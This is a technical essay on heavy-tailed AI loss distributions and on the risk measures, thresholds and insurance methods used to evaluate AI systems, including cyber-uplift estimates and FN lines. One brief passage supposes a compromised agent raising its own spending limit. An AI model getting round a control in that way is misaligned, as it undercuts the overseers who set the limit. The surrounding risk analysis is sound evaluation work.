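| $1 billion | $38 million | $20 million | $11 million | $4.7 million |
| $100 billion | $249 million | $74 million | $23 million | $5.5 million |
| $10 trillion | $1.6 billion | $251 million | $41 million | $5.8 million |
| None | infinite | infinite | infinite | $6.0 million |

Raising the cap on losses from $1 billion to $10 trillion increases the mean by less than a quarter when the tail index is 1.2, but multiplies it by twelve when the index is 0.74. The argument that the mean must be finite because the world is finite is therefore of little help when the index is well below 1, because the mean depends heavily on which limit the analyst picks.

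Past losses provide little evidence for choosing between the higher caps. At an index of 0.74, only one loss in 5,000 exceeds $100 billion, so about 82% of records with 1,000 losses would contain none that large. Those records would look the same whether the true cap was $100 billion or $10 trillion, although the mean loss is more than three times as large under the higher cap.

Spreading exposure over several independent losses, which normally reduces risk, can raise the quantiles of the total loss when the losses have an infinite-mean tail. Chen and colleagues proved that this can happen even after the losses are capped at a high level. For example, with an index of 0.74 and a cap of $10 trillion, splitting exposure equally between two independent losses raises every quantile up to the 99.99% level, compared with exposure to one loss.

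### How the cap can decide the verdict

The model of Anterola and colleagues shows how much can depend on the cap. Under their assumptions, an AI model available only to vetted customers would enable about 40 successful ransomware and data-theft attacks on large companies each year. At a fixed $4 million each, these attacks account for about half of the $0.32 billion total. Suppose instead that the harm from each attack follows the Pareto distribution above, with a smallest loss of $1 million and an index of 0.74, and everything else is unchanged.

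| Harm from each attack on a large company | Total expected harm per year | Compared with the $1 billion reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed at $4 million | $0.32 billion | Below |
| Pareto, capped at $1 billion | $0.98 billion | Below |
| Pareto, capped at $100 billion | $3.1 billion | Above |
| Pareto, capped at $10 trillion | $10.3 billion | Above |

The conclusion changes at a cap of about $1.1 billion. A cap that low would be hard to defend, since the company hit by the Change Healthcare attack in 2024 projected a cost of $2.3 billion. Using a fixed cost of $4 million is equivalent to assuming a Pareto distribution with a cap of about $9 million. These caps are not estimates of real harm, because the tail index comes from counts of victims rather than dollars.

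An evaluator can make this assumption visible by reporting both the expected loss and the cap at which the verdict changes. Readers can then compare that cap with the largest known losses and with any limits on what the system can do. For public access in the same model, no such cap exists, because the expected harm is far above the reference even with fixed amounts, and a heavier tail would only increase it.

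A developer that wants a low estimate can easily get one by lowering the cap. With an index of 0.74, lowering the cap from $100 billion to $10 billion cuts the mean nearly in half, and the change might look like a modest correction for realism. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends leaving a margin of safety for uncertainty in the estimates. It also notes that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. A twofold margin would not cover the differences between the caps in the table.

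### Taleb and Cirillo's shadow mean

Two analysts who agree on the cap can still get different means, because there are several ways to impose it. *Truncation* removes all losses above H and scales up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. An *absorbing barrier* counts every larger loss as H, as in the formula above. Taleb and Cirillo propose a smooth transformation instead. If L is the smallest loss, they replace each loss y with

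z = L − H ln((H − y)/(H − L)).

For losses far below the cap, z is almost the same as y. With a cap of $10 trillion, a loss of $100 billion becomes about $100.5 billion. As y approaches the cap, z grows without limit, and a loss of $9.9 trillion becomes about $46 trillion. An analyst can therefore fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the tail of the transformed losses, even if the fitted tail index is below 1.

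Reversing the transformation then gives a finite mean for the original losses. Taleb and Cirillo call it the shadow mean because it is not immediately visible in the data. For losses above a tail cut-off u, it is

shadow mean = u + (H − u) · e^k · k^α · Γ(1 − α, k), where k = αβ/H.

Here β is the scale of the fitted distribution, and Γ(1 − α, k) is the upper incomplete gamma function, which most statistical software can calculate. For a pure Pareto distribution, αβ equals θ. The next table compares the three methods, again with a smallest loss of $1 million and an index of 0.74.

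| Cap | Truncation | Shadow mean | Absorbing barrier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | $14 million | $18 million | $20 million |
| $100 billion | $54 million | $67 million | $74 million |
| $10 trillion | $185 million | $227 million | $251 million |

Taleb and Cirillo prefer the smooth method because it avoids an abrupt break in the distribution at H. They write that cutting off a Pareto tail gives a higher mean than their method, particularly when α is below 1. With α held at 0.74, the absorbing barrier does give a higher mean, but truncation does not. The choice of method changes the mean by at most about 40%, while the choice of cap changes it more than twelvefold.

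The shadow mean is most useful when the upper limit is known. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies it to war deaths, which cannot exceed the world's population. At the lower cut-offs, the shadow mean is almost three times the average death toll of the recorded wars, because the record is unlikely to contain wars near the limit. With a limit of 9 billion people, the shadow mean for wars with more than 145,000 deaths is about 40 million deaths. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) uses the same approach for pandemics.

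Estimates of the world's population differ little, and a small error in the limit has little effect on the mean. At an index of 0.74, raising the limit by 25% raises the mean by about 6%. Plausible limits on the cost of AI errors range from the value of one company to a large part of the world economy. The shadow mean is useful when the limit is known, but it can't be used to find the limit.

### Enforced and assumed caps

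Capping losses only in a calculation changes the estimate without reducing the danger. Permissions, transaction limits and backups can cap the losses themselves. Suppose an agent's errors each cost at least $1,000, the costs have a tail index of 0.74, and the agent can only cause losses by spending from an account that never holds more than $100,000. The mean cost of an error is then about $9,900, and the evaluator doesn't need to know how the tail would continue above $100,000. A cap of this kind would give even system A, from the earlier comparison, a finite mean.

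The cap must cover the total loss from an incident. A limit of $10,000 per payment doesn't prevent an agent from losing $10 million through 1,000 payments. Restricting an agent's access to money also doesn't prevent other kinds of harm, such as sending a customer's medical records to the wrong person. Rollback caps the loss from a mistaken database change only if somebody notices the mistake while a clean backup still exists and before other people have acted on the wrong data.

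Controls can also fail. In the $100,000 example, suppose the control fails in one error out of 100, and the loss can then reach $10 trillion. The mean cost rises from about $9,900 to about $25,000. If the control failed in one error out of 1,000, the mean would be about $11,400. If nothing else limited the loss, the mean would be infinite at any failure rate above zero. The evaluator therefore needs evidence of how often the control fails and whether it tends to fail in the same situations as the agent. For example, if a compromised agent can raise its own spending limit, the limit is least reliable when large losses are most likely.

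Powers (2010), in *Infinite‐mean losses*, found that insurance policy limits cannot prevent infinite means. A limit makes the mean of a single claim finite, but the mean of the insurer's total may still be infinite because the limit does not restrict the number of claims. In the previous section's example of a faulty update, the total had an infinite mean even though no customer lost more than $500.

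Taleb and Cirillo describe a similar problem for reinsurers, companies that insure other insurers. Reinsurance contracts almost always have a maximum claim, but a reinsurer can hold many contracts on the same source of risk, and each new one raises its maximum loss. An AI provider faces the same problem if one model runs in thousands of deployments, each with its own spending limit. A single fault could reach the limit in all of them at once, so the provider's maximum loss is the sum of the limits.

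A regulator estimating the harm to society cannot use an insurer's limit as the cap, because the customer or other victims bear any loss above that limit.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem and Nordhaus's reply

Even a loss with a known upper limit in dollars can have an infinite expected effect on people's welfare. The economist Martin Weitzman reached this conclusion about climate change in 2009, in a result now called the dismal theorem. Chen and colleagues cite it as a case where standard cost–benefit analysis fails.

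The argument depends on how much an extra dollar is worth to people who have lost nearly everything. Suppose a catastrophe leaves people with a fraction c of their present consumption and makes an extra dollar worth c^(−η) times as much to them as it is today. With η = 2, people who have lost 90% of their consumption value an extra dollar 100 times as much. If the probability that c falls below a small level ε is ε^k, the value of an extra dollar has a tail index of k/η. With k = 1.5 and η = 2, the index is 0.75, so the expected value of an extra dollar is infinite, even though nobody can lose more than 100% of their consumption.

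An analyst who took this result literally would recommend giving up almost any amount today to have slightly more after a catastrophe. William Nordhaus replied the same year that the theorem requires special assumptions: the tail must be heavy enough, and the value of extra consumption must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero.

If consumption cannot fall below some minimum, the expected value becomes finite. In the example, an extra dollar after the catastrophe is worth on average about 37 times as much as today if the minimum is 1% of present consumption, and about 123 times as much if it is 0.1%. Nordhaus's objection therefore removes the infinity, but the result now depends on the minimum, as it did on the cap on dollar losses, and there is little evidence for where to set that minimum.

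This dispute matters for thresholds on harm to a whole society, but it matters little for a company deciding whether to let an agent edit its files, because the company's worst loss would leave most people's consumption unchanged.

### Thresholds that need no mean

Some AI thresholds are based on what a model can do rather than on expected harm. The lowest cyber threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A model would need stronger safeguards if it completed the whole attack within a fixed computing budget at a rate distinguishable from zero. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Anterola and colleagues point out that this threshold would stay the same even if their dollar estimates changed.

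They wanted to prevent one lucky completion from deciding the result, so they require the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval to be above zero. But the lower end is above zero as soon as a model completes the attack once, however many times it has tried. Requiring a minimum completion rate or several completions would serve their purpose better. For AI that speeds up AI research, they propose a threshold of progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. This threshold also requires no estimate of harm.

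California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk by the size of an event. According to Anterola and colleagues' summary, both laws cover risks of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. In SB 53, the harm must come from a single incident. The chance of an event this large is well defined whether or not the mean loss is finite. But the definition doesn't specify how small that chance must be, so it isn't a complete risk threshold. SB 53 penalizes developers for failing to follow their own safety policies, not for exceeding a common level of risk.

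A single loss of $1 billion is also very different from an expected loss of $1 billion a year. Suppose one system enables 200,000 thefts of $10,000 each year, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The first has an expected loss of $2 billion a year but never causes a catastrophe as the laws define it. The second has an expected loss of $100 million a year, but the disaster would be a hundred times the $1 billion in the legal definition. Anterola and colleagues warn about this mismatch and use $1 billion a year only as a rough reference. Most of the harm in their public-access estimate comes from frequent, fairly small attacks.

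A regulator could complete the legal definition by adding a maximum yearly chance, much as aviation rules limit how often catastrophic failures may occur. In the example of vetted customers, there are about 40 attacks a year, and their costs follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 0.74. Each attack has about a 0.6% chance of costing more than $1 billion, so the chance of at least one such loss in a year is about 22%, whether losses are capped at $100 billion or $10 trillion. That chance still depends on the tail index, and would be about 8% with an index of 0.9 and 47% with an index of 0.6. If every attack caused a fixed $4 million in harm, the chance would be zero.

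Murray and colleagues describe their final output in a similar form, as an X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damages. Such a statement makes sense without a finite mean, but their simulation does not quite produce it. Each run draws one value for the average damage per attack and leaves out the variation between attacks. The simulation therefore gives the chance that the *expected* yearly damage exceeds $Y, which may be much lower or higher than the chance that the actual damage does.

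An analyst can estimate the chance that actual damage in a year exceeds $Y by adding a second level to the simulation. For each draw of the uncertain quantities, including the tail index, the analyst simulates many separate years of attacks, gives each attack its own cost, and counts the years in which the total exceeds $Y. Murray and colleagues list a two-level simulation as a possible extension of their method. It works even when the mean is infinite, because each simulated year's total is finite and the analyst does not average the totals.

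## Quantile, tail-average and worst-case criteria

The expected loss is one way to summarize a distribution of losses as a number that a company or regulator can compare with a limit. Banks, insurers and safety regulators use several others. Some of these stay finite when the mean does not, because they leave out some information, usually the size of the largest losses.

### Quantiles

A quantile, or Value-at-Risk, is the loss that a system exceeds with a stated small probability. It is finite for every distribution of finite losses. Its main weakness is that it does not depend on the size of the losses beyond it. Suppose one in 2,000 of an agent's errors destroys a customer's database. If those are its costliest errors, the 99.9% quantile of its cost per error is the same whether each one costs $10 million or $10 billion. A limit on that quantile therefore gives the developer no reason to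 spend money on making these errors less expensive.

The probability also has to refer to the right unit. Suppose system A, whose errors cost at least $1,000 with a tail index of 0.8, makes 100 errors a year. One error in 100 costs more than about $316,000, so A makes about one such error a year. A's worst error of the year has a 1% chance of costing more than about $99 million. Both figures are 99% quantiles, and a report that gives only one should state which it is.

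If errors are independent, an evaluator can estimate a quantile within the range of the data without assuming anything about the tail. Among 2,000 errors, about 20 should cost more than the 99% quantile. The interval from the 30th-largest recorded cost to the 12th-largest contains the true quantile about 96% of the time. For system A, that interval would typically run from about $190,000 to $600,000.

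An estimate of a quantile beyond the observed losses depends heavily on the tail index, α. For a Pareto distribution with a smallest loss of 1, the 99.9% quantile is 1,000^(1/α), which is about 2,150 when α is 0.9 and about 19,300, or nine times as large, when α is 0.7. To narrow an estimated α of 0.8 to the range from 0.7 to 0.9, an evaluator would need about 250 losses in the tail, far more than most records contain.

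A quantile suits a company that would go bankrupt at some level of loss, because a larger loss makes no difference to its owners. It is a poor criterion for a regulator, since customers and bystanders bear whatever the company cannot pay.

### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall is the average loss among the worst stated share of cases, so it does count the losses beyond the quantile. At level p, it is

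ES = (1/(1 − p)) ∫ VaR_u du, taken from u = p to 1,

where VaR_u is the quantile at level u. For a Pareto distribution with α above 1, the integral works out as α/(α − 1) times the quantile. For other power laws, the ratio approaches this value at high levels. Expected shortfall is therefore twice the quantile at α = 2, three times at 1.5 and 11 times at 1.1.

When α is 1 or less, expected shortfall is infinite at every level. Averaging the worst 5% of cases gives the same result as averaging the worst 0.1%, because both include the part of the tail that makes the average infinite.

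When the tail index α is just above 1, expected shortfall is finite but almost impossible to estimate by averaging the worst recorded losses. At α = 1.1, the error in such an average shrinks only as n^(−1/11), so halving it takes about 2,000 times as much data. Fitting a tail index first avoids this slow convergence. But the upper limit on expected shortfall is infinite if the interval for the index includes 1, as most of Eling and colleagues' intervals for financial cyber losses do.

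The tail average is much more useful when something caps the losses. If system A could spend only from an account holding $100,000, and could do no other harm, the worst 5% of its errors would cost about $82,000 on average. The 95% quantile, about $42,000, would make the same errors look less severe.

### Why coherent and convex measures fail

Expected shortfall belongs to a class that financial mathematicians call coherent risk measures. A coherent measure satisfies four conditions:

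- A system whose losses are always at least as large never gets a lower value.
- Adding a certain loss of $100 raises the value by $100.
- Doubling every loss doubles the value.
- The value for two sets of losses combined is no higher than the sum of their separate values.

Convex risk measures replace the last two conditions with the weaker requirement that a mixture of two sets of losses has a value no higher than the weighted average of their separate values. Both classes reflect the idea that diversification should not be treated as adding risk.

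Convex risk measures that depend only on a loss's distribution fail when the mean is infinite, because they never give the average of equally risky losses a higher value than each loss has alone. Suppose a loss is $0 in two of three equally likely cases and $300 in the third. Now take three losses with this distribution, arranged so that exactly one of them is $300 in each case. Their average is always $100, and a certain loss of $100 has a value of $100. The three losses have the same value because they have the same distribution, and their average cannot have a higher one. Each loss must therefore have a value of at least $100, which is its mean.

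The same argument works with any number of equally likely cases, so if system A's losses are capped at some amount, the value for the capped losses must be at least their mean. Removing the cap cannot lower the value. Since the capped mean grows without limit as the cap rises, the value for the uncapped losses must be infinite.

In *Risk Measures for Non‐Integrable Random Variables*, Delbaen (2009) proved a more general version. If a class of losses contains every rearrangement of its members and everything smaller, a coherent risk measure can be finite throughout the class only if all the losses have finite means. An evaluator therefore cannot avoid the problem by choosing a different coherent measure.

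### Range Value-at-Risk

Chen and Wang list Range Value-at-Risk among the measures that work for infinite-mean losses. It is the average of the quantiles between two levels, such as 99.9% and 99.99%. It covers more of the tail than a single quantile, and it stays finite because it leaves out losses above the upper level, here the worst 0.01%. The table compares the three measures for Pareto distributions, in multiples of the smallest loss.

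| Tail index | 99.9% quantile | Range Value-at-Risk, 99.9% to 99.99% | Expected shortfall, worst 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 19,300 | 84,200 | infinite |
| 0.9 | 2,150 | 6,280 | infinite |
| 1.1 | 534 | 1,230 | 5,870 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 179 | 300 |
| 2 | 32 | 48 | 63 |

Range Value-at-Risk captures more than half of the expected shortfall at a tail index of 1.5, but about a fifth at 1.1. At 0.7, raising the upper level from 99.99% to 99.999% increases Range Value-at-Risk from 84,200 to about 282,000, so the upper level matters in much the same way as a cap on losses. However, the evaluator states this limit as a probability, which readers may find easier to judge than a maximum loss in dollars.

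Range Value-at-Risk is also not coherent, so its value for two combined sets of losses can exceed the sum of their separate values. But it is fairly stable to estimate. With 100,000 errors, an evaluator drops the 10 largest losses and averages the next 90, so no single enormous loss can change the result much. This makes it a good way to compare two versions of the same agent, provided that a separate rule covers the cases it leaves out.

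### Limits on how often catastrophes happen

Aviation regulators limit how often a catastrophic failure may occur, without estimating an average cost. Murray and colleagues cite the US rule as an example of a concrete risk threshold. A failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

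This limit applies to each type of failure separately. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems accounted for about 10% of accidents, or four per 10 million flight hours, and the target was set at less than one per 10 million to improve on this. Dividing that target among an assumed 100 types of failure that could cause a fatal accident on a large aircraft gives each type a limit of one per billion hours.

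Nobody has a comparable list of catastrophic failure types for an AI agent. If an agent had 100,000 such types, each just within the aviation limit of one per billion hours, a catastrophic failure would occur every 10,000 hours on average. A similar rule for AI would therefore have to limit the total rate of catastrophic failures.

It would also be hard to show that an agent meets such a limit. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. Aircraft engineers can instead multiply the failure rates of independent parts. If a crash requires three independent systems to fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, the combined rate is one per billion hours. This calculation would not apply to three copies of the same language model checking one another, because they are likely to share faults.

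A limit on crash frequency works well for aircraft partly because the number of people one crash can kill is bounded. A limit on the yearly chance of an AI loss above $1 billion would apply equally to a loss of $2 billion and one of $2 trillion. The natural extension is to set several loss thresholds and allow a smaller yearly chance of exceeding each higher one.

### Frequency–fatality lines

Regulators of chemical plants and other industrial hazards do this with frequency–fatality lines, usually called FN lines. An FN curve is an exceedance curve for deaths, showing how many accidents per year kill n or more people. According to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, the limit usually has the form

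yearly frequency of accidents with n or more deaths ≤ C/n^s,

where C sets the height of the line and s its steepness. On logarithmic axes, it is a straight line with slope −s. A system that lies exactly on the line has a power-law tail with a tail index of s.

A line with slope −1 therefore corresponds to a tail index of exactly 1. The expected number of deaths per year is the sum of the frequencies for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which for a system on this line is

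C × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …).

This sum grows without limit, so a system can stay within the line at every size and still have infinite expected harm. With C = 0.001, the expected harm is about 0.0075 deaths a year if the maximum is 1,000 deaths, and about 0.023 if it is 8 billion. Raising the maximum increases the expected harm much less here than it does for a tail index well below 1.

TU Delft describes an F-N criterion line with slope −1 as risk neutral. Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, reasons that this is because frequency times deaths is the same value, C, at every point on the line. This reasoning holds for a system with one possible accident of a fixed size. If a system on the line can have accidents of every size, each tenfold range of deaths adds about 2.3C to its expected harm.

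The Dutch line for industrial installations has slope −2 and C = 0.001, so accidents with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times rarer. A system on this line has a finite mean of about 0.0016 deaths a year, even if the number of deaths in an accident has no maximum. A Dutch advisory committee has also proposed limiting the national average number of deaths plus three standard deviations. That criterion is less suitable for heavy tails than the mean, because at a tail index of 2 the standard deviation is infinite while the mean is still finite.

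If a line limiting the frequency of losses has no maximum loss, checking compliance requires evidence about losses larger than any on record. Suppose a regulator allows an AI system to cause losses above $1 million with a frequency of 1% a year, and lowers the permitted frequency tenfold for each tenfold increase in the loss threshold (a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes). An agent causes losses above $1 million at a tenth of the permitted rate, with a tail index of 0.8. At $100 million, its rate is about a quarter of the limit, so an evaluator whose records stop there would find that it complies. But it exceeds the limit for thresholds above $100 billion.

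Some regulators sort risks into bands instead of using a single threshold. The UK Health and Safety Executive's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* separates intolerable risks from broadly acceptable ones. Risks between the two are tolerable only if the operator has reduced them as low as reasonably practicable. An AI regulator could copy these bands, but if it normally judged the middle one by comparing the cost of a safeguard with the average harm prevented, it would need a different test, because with an infinite mean that comparison could justify almost any expense.

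### Evans and Verlander's objections

In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) argued that criterion FN-lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. Whether a system passes depends only on the point where its curve comes closest to the line, or exceeds it by the most. A system whose curve touches the line at one accident size gets the same result as one whose curve touches it everywhere, although the second does much more harm.

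The inconsistency appears when a regulator combines systems. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example of two systems, each with a limit of 1/n. One has 0.1 accidents a year that each kill 10 people, and the other has 0.01 accidents a year that each kill 100, so both are exactly at the limit.

The limit for the two systems together should be 2/n accidents a year with n or more deaths. They have 0.11 accidents a year with 10 or more deaths, which is 55% of the limit of 0.2. For 100 or more deaths, they are at 50% of the limit. The two systems therefore have a wide margin when assessed together, although neither has any margin on its own.

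A developer could use this effect to pass a safety review by assessing two failing AI products as one. If both accident rates were 50% higher, for example, each system would fail on its own, but together they would reach only about 83% of the combined limit. Regulators can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what counts as one system.

Evans and Verlander recommend minimizing expected disutility, meaning the average harm from accidents. Average harm adds up consistently when systems are combined, but it cannot rank systems when it is infinite for all of them. Evans and Verlander's criticism of FN lines still holds in that case, but their recommendation works only with a measure of harm whose average is finite.

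### Worst cases and families of distributions

Evans and Verlander also point out that an FN line amounts to a minimax rule, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. The simplest form of minimax requires no probabilities. However, if losses have no upper limit, every option has an unlimited worst case and the rule cannot rank them. In practice, an evaluator has to list scenarios, and the result depends on which ones are included.

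Suppose a company uses minimax to choose between two agents, preferring the one with the smaller worst-case loss. Across the scenarios on its list, the first agent would lose at most $5 million and the second at most $8 million, so the company prefers the first. Then somebody adds a scenario in which an attacker takes over the agent's account. The first agent has wider permissions and would lose $50 million, while the second would lose $10 million. The ranking reverses, even if the chance of such an attack is one in a billion. Minimax is most defensible when permissions or account limits fix the worst case, so that it doesn't depend on which scenarios people think of.

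A less extreme approach is to use the worst expected loss across several probability distributions. Engineers call this distributionally robust optimization. In *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures*, Föllmer and Weber connect it to Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 proposal to relax the standard axioms of expected utility.

For bounded losses, a coherent risk measure is the highest expected loss over a family of distributions, as *Coherent Risk Measure on L⁰* (2024) describes. For example, expected shortfall for the worst 5% of cases is the highest expected loss over all distributions in which no event is more than 20 times as likely as in the assumed distribution.

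The choice of family matters as much here as the choice of scenarios does for minimax. If an evaluator admits Pareto distributions with tail indices from 1.1 to 1.5, the worst mean is 11 times the smallest possible loss. Lowering the bottom of the range to 1.05 raises the worst mean to 21 times that loss, and lowering it to 1 makes the worst mean infinite. Once the family includes a distribution with an infinite mean, the other distributions have no effect on the result.

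Robust bounds are more useful for probabilities than for means. For tail indices between 0.7 and 0.9, the probability that the loss from an error exceeds 1,000 times the smallest loss is between 0.2% and 0.8%. An evaluator who uses 0.8% has a cautious, finite figure that accounts for uncertainty about the tail. The same approach works for quantiles.

### Asking insurers to price imagined disasters

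An AI company that writes the scenarios for its own worst-case analysis may prefer mild ones. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (August 2026) proposed that the US government write the scenarios and have insurers estimate the losses. They based the proposal on the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, through which the government shares the cost of extreme attacks with insurers.

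Each year, the Treasury publishes a description of an imaginary attack. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centers in Virginia and launch a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. The description gives the coordinates of the crash and assumes that cloud service returns within 168 hours. Insurers estimate the total losses and work out how much they and the government would pay. All but the smallest relevant insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. Losses exceeded $240 billion in one modeled attack on nuclear power plants.

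An estimate for one specified disaster is finite whatever the tail index, so this exercise avoids the problem of an infinite mean. It could help a regulator estimate how bad an AI-related outage would be and which safeguards would reduce the damage. The exercise is also cheap, since the terrorism program costs $4 million to $7 million a year. But the loss depends on details such as the outage's 168-hour duration. A month-long outage would cost much more, and the insurers' answers would not show whether it was more or less likely than the 168-hour one.

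*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller version in which underwriters estimate each scenario's probability as well as its cost. An agency multiplies the two for each scenario and adds up the results. The paper's mathematical model assumes that catastrophes have a finite mean cost, so it cannot help establish whether they do. The sum also leaves out events that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues warn that someone who has worked through many scenarios may underestimate the events that are still missing.

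They also acknowledge that the estimates cannot be checked without a real catastrophe. They model underwriters' errors but assume that these average out to zero. That may be optimistic if many insurers rely on the same software, because a fault in it would push many estimates in the same direction. Moody's is already developing a commercial tool for the terrorism exercise.

Carpenter and colleagues concede that AI disasters could be global or could trigger one another, which would make them much harder to describe than a terrorist attack. They reply that terrorism insurance also seemed hopeless in autumn 2001. That comparison is a reason to try the exercise, but not to rely on its totals.

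Insurers would have to estimate more than the claims they expect to pay. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. In the filing, Anthropic also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to compensate others without limit. An evaluator could not derive a worst case from either the available insurance or these contracts.

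### First-order stochastic dominance

A decision-maker choosing between two systems may not need to summarize either one's losses as a single number. One system first-order stochastically dominates another if, for every x, its chance of causing a loss above x is no higher than the other's. Anyone who prefers smaller losses should then choose the dominant system, whatever their attitude to risk.

Comparing agents by their chance of exceeding each loss size can rank some agents that the mean cannot. It always favours an agent that errs less often than an otherwise identical one. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*, note that a Pareto distribution with a smaller tail index is larger in this sense. If two agents have the same error rate and the same smallest loss, the one with a tail index of 0.9 is therefore better than the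 one with 0.7, because it is less likely to exceed any given loss above that minimum.

First-order dominance often cannot rank two systems. System B errs twice as often as system A but has a lighter tail, so their exceedance curves cross and neither dominates. Dominance is also hard to verify, because an evaluator can compare the curves directly only at sizes that appear in the data.

Economists often turn to a weaker form of dominance when first-order dominance gives no answer. Convex order ranks one distribution as more spread out than another if the expected value of every convex function is at least as high under the first as under the second. Chen and Wang explain that this comparison may not work for losses with infinite means, because the expectations of increasing convex functions are all infinite.

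### The overtaking criterion

Systems A and B can still be compared by capping each loss and then raising the cap. With a cap of $10,000, A has a lower expected cost per task than B. Their expected costs are equal at a cap of about $20,000. Above that, B's is always lower, and the difference grows without limit as the cap rises.

Economists used an overtaking criterion in the 1960s to compare long-term plans with infinite total utility. Chen and Wang adapt it to losses by subtracting one system's quantiles from the other's before adding anything up. A decision-maker prefers loss X to loss Y if

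∫ [v(q_X(p)) − v(q_Y(p))] dp < 0, taken from p = 0 to 1.

Here q_X(p) is the quantile of X at level p, and v gives the disutility of a loss, which in the simplest case is the loss in dollars. Suppose a new version of system A makes every error $50 more expensive. Both versions have an infinite mean, so the difference between their means is undefined. But their quantiles differ by $50 at every level, so the integral is $50 and the old version is better.

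The criterion can also give absurd results, because the far end of the tail can outweigh everything else. For example, if one agent's errors cost at least $1 million, with a tail index of 0.80, and another's cost at least $1,000, with a tail index of 0.79, the overtaking criterion with v in dollars favours the first agent. Yet the first agent is more likely to cause a loss above any given size from $1,000 up to about $10^243, which is more money than could ever exist. An evaluator should therefore check the loss size at which the ranking changes. For A and B it changes at $20,000, so the preference for B is easy to defend.

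### The St. Petersburg game and bounded utility

Few people would pay more than $20 to play the St. Petersburg lottery, as Chen and Wang observe, even though its expected payment is infinite. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people care about the logarithm of money rather than the amount. Since the lottery pays 2^n dollars with probability 1/2^n, the expected logarithm of the payment is

∑ n ln 2/2^n = 2 ln 2 = ln 4,

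so a player with no other wealth would value the game at $4.

This solves the original puzzle, but a lottery that pays e^(2^n) dollars has an infinite expected logarithm, so the paradox returns. Any utility function without an upper limit has the same problem, since there is always a lottery whose prizes grow fast enough to make expected utility infinite. Bounding the utility function removes the problem for every lottery.

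Bernoulli's solution does not carry over to the cost of AI errors. For someone who is risk-averse, each extra dollar of loss hurts at least as much as the one before. Disutility then grows at least in proportion to the loss, so if the mean loss is infinite, the expected disutility is too. It can be finite only if very large losses count for less than their dollar amount.

One way to get a finite mean is to take the square root of each loss. System A's costs have a tail index of 0.8, so their square roots have a tail index of 1.6 and a finite mean. But one loss of $3 million then counts for less than two losses of $1 million. This favours concentrating harm in a single disaster, which the Dutch line with slope −2 is meant to discourage.

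Another approach is to count the cost of an error only up to some maximum. A company with limited liability, for example, might use the amount it is worth. The expected cost is then finite, but it depends on the maximum.

Capping the losses that count can also encourage reckless choices. A company worth $1 billion that counts no loss above that amount would prefer a 50% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage to a sure loss of $600 million, because it counts the gamble as an expected loss of only $500 million. The cap may reflect the interests of the company's owners, but a regulator has to count the full $1 trillion.

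## Ruin, reserves and running many copies

A company fails when its losses exceed what it can pay. The chance of this, called the ruin probability, is usable even when the mean loss is infinite, as long as it refers to a fixed period. It can help a company decide how much money to hold and how many copies of an AI system to run.

### Reserves, income and losses

Actuaries still use the basic model of ruin that Filip Lundberg introduced in 1903 and Harald Cramér later developed. In the Cramér–Lundberg model, a company starts with reserves u, earns a steady income of c a year, and suffers losses at random times, on average λ times a year. After t years it has

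u + ct − X_t,

where X_t is the total of all losses so far. Ruin occurs when this amount first drops below zero.

If the mean loss is finite and income exceeds expected losses, the company has some chance of surviving forever. With a light tail, modest reserves make that chance very high. Suppose losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $1 million, and income is 25% above expected losses. The chance of eventual ruin is then 0.8e^(−u/5), where u is the company's reserves in millions of dollars, so every extra $11.5 million of reserves divides the chance of ruin by ten.

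### Why eventual ruin is certain

If the mean loss is infinite, no constant income can prevent the company's eventual ruin. If every loss were capped, the mean loss would be finite but would grow without limit as the cap rose. With a high enough cap, average yearly losses would therefore exceed the company's income, and by the law of large numbers the company would eventually run out of money. Its actual losses are at least as large as the capped ones, so they ruin it at least as soon.

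Suppose a company has an income of $1 billion a year, and its AI agents cause ten incidents a year, each costing at least $1 million, with a tail index of 0.8. If no single loss could exceed $100 billion, expected losses would be about $460 million a year and the business would look very profitable. Expected losses would exceed income only if the cap were above about $3.9 trillion. Ruin is therefore certain only if single losses can reach several trillion dollars, and even then the company might survive for centuries first.

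Like expected loss, the probability of eventual ruin is a poor criterion because it is the same for every system with an infinite mean, however large the reserves and however rare the errors. It is not much better when the mean is barely finite. At a tail index of 1.2, the probability falls only as u^(−0.2), where u is the reserves, so cutting it tenfold requires about 100,000 times the reserves.

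### Ruin within a stated period

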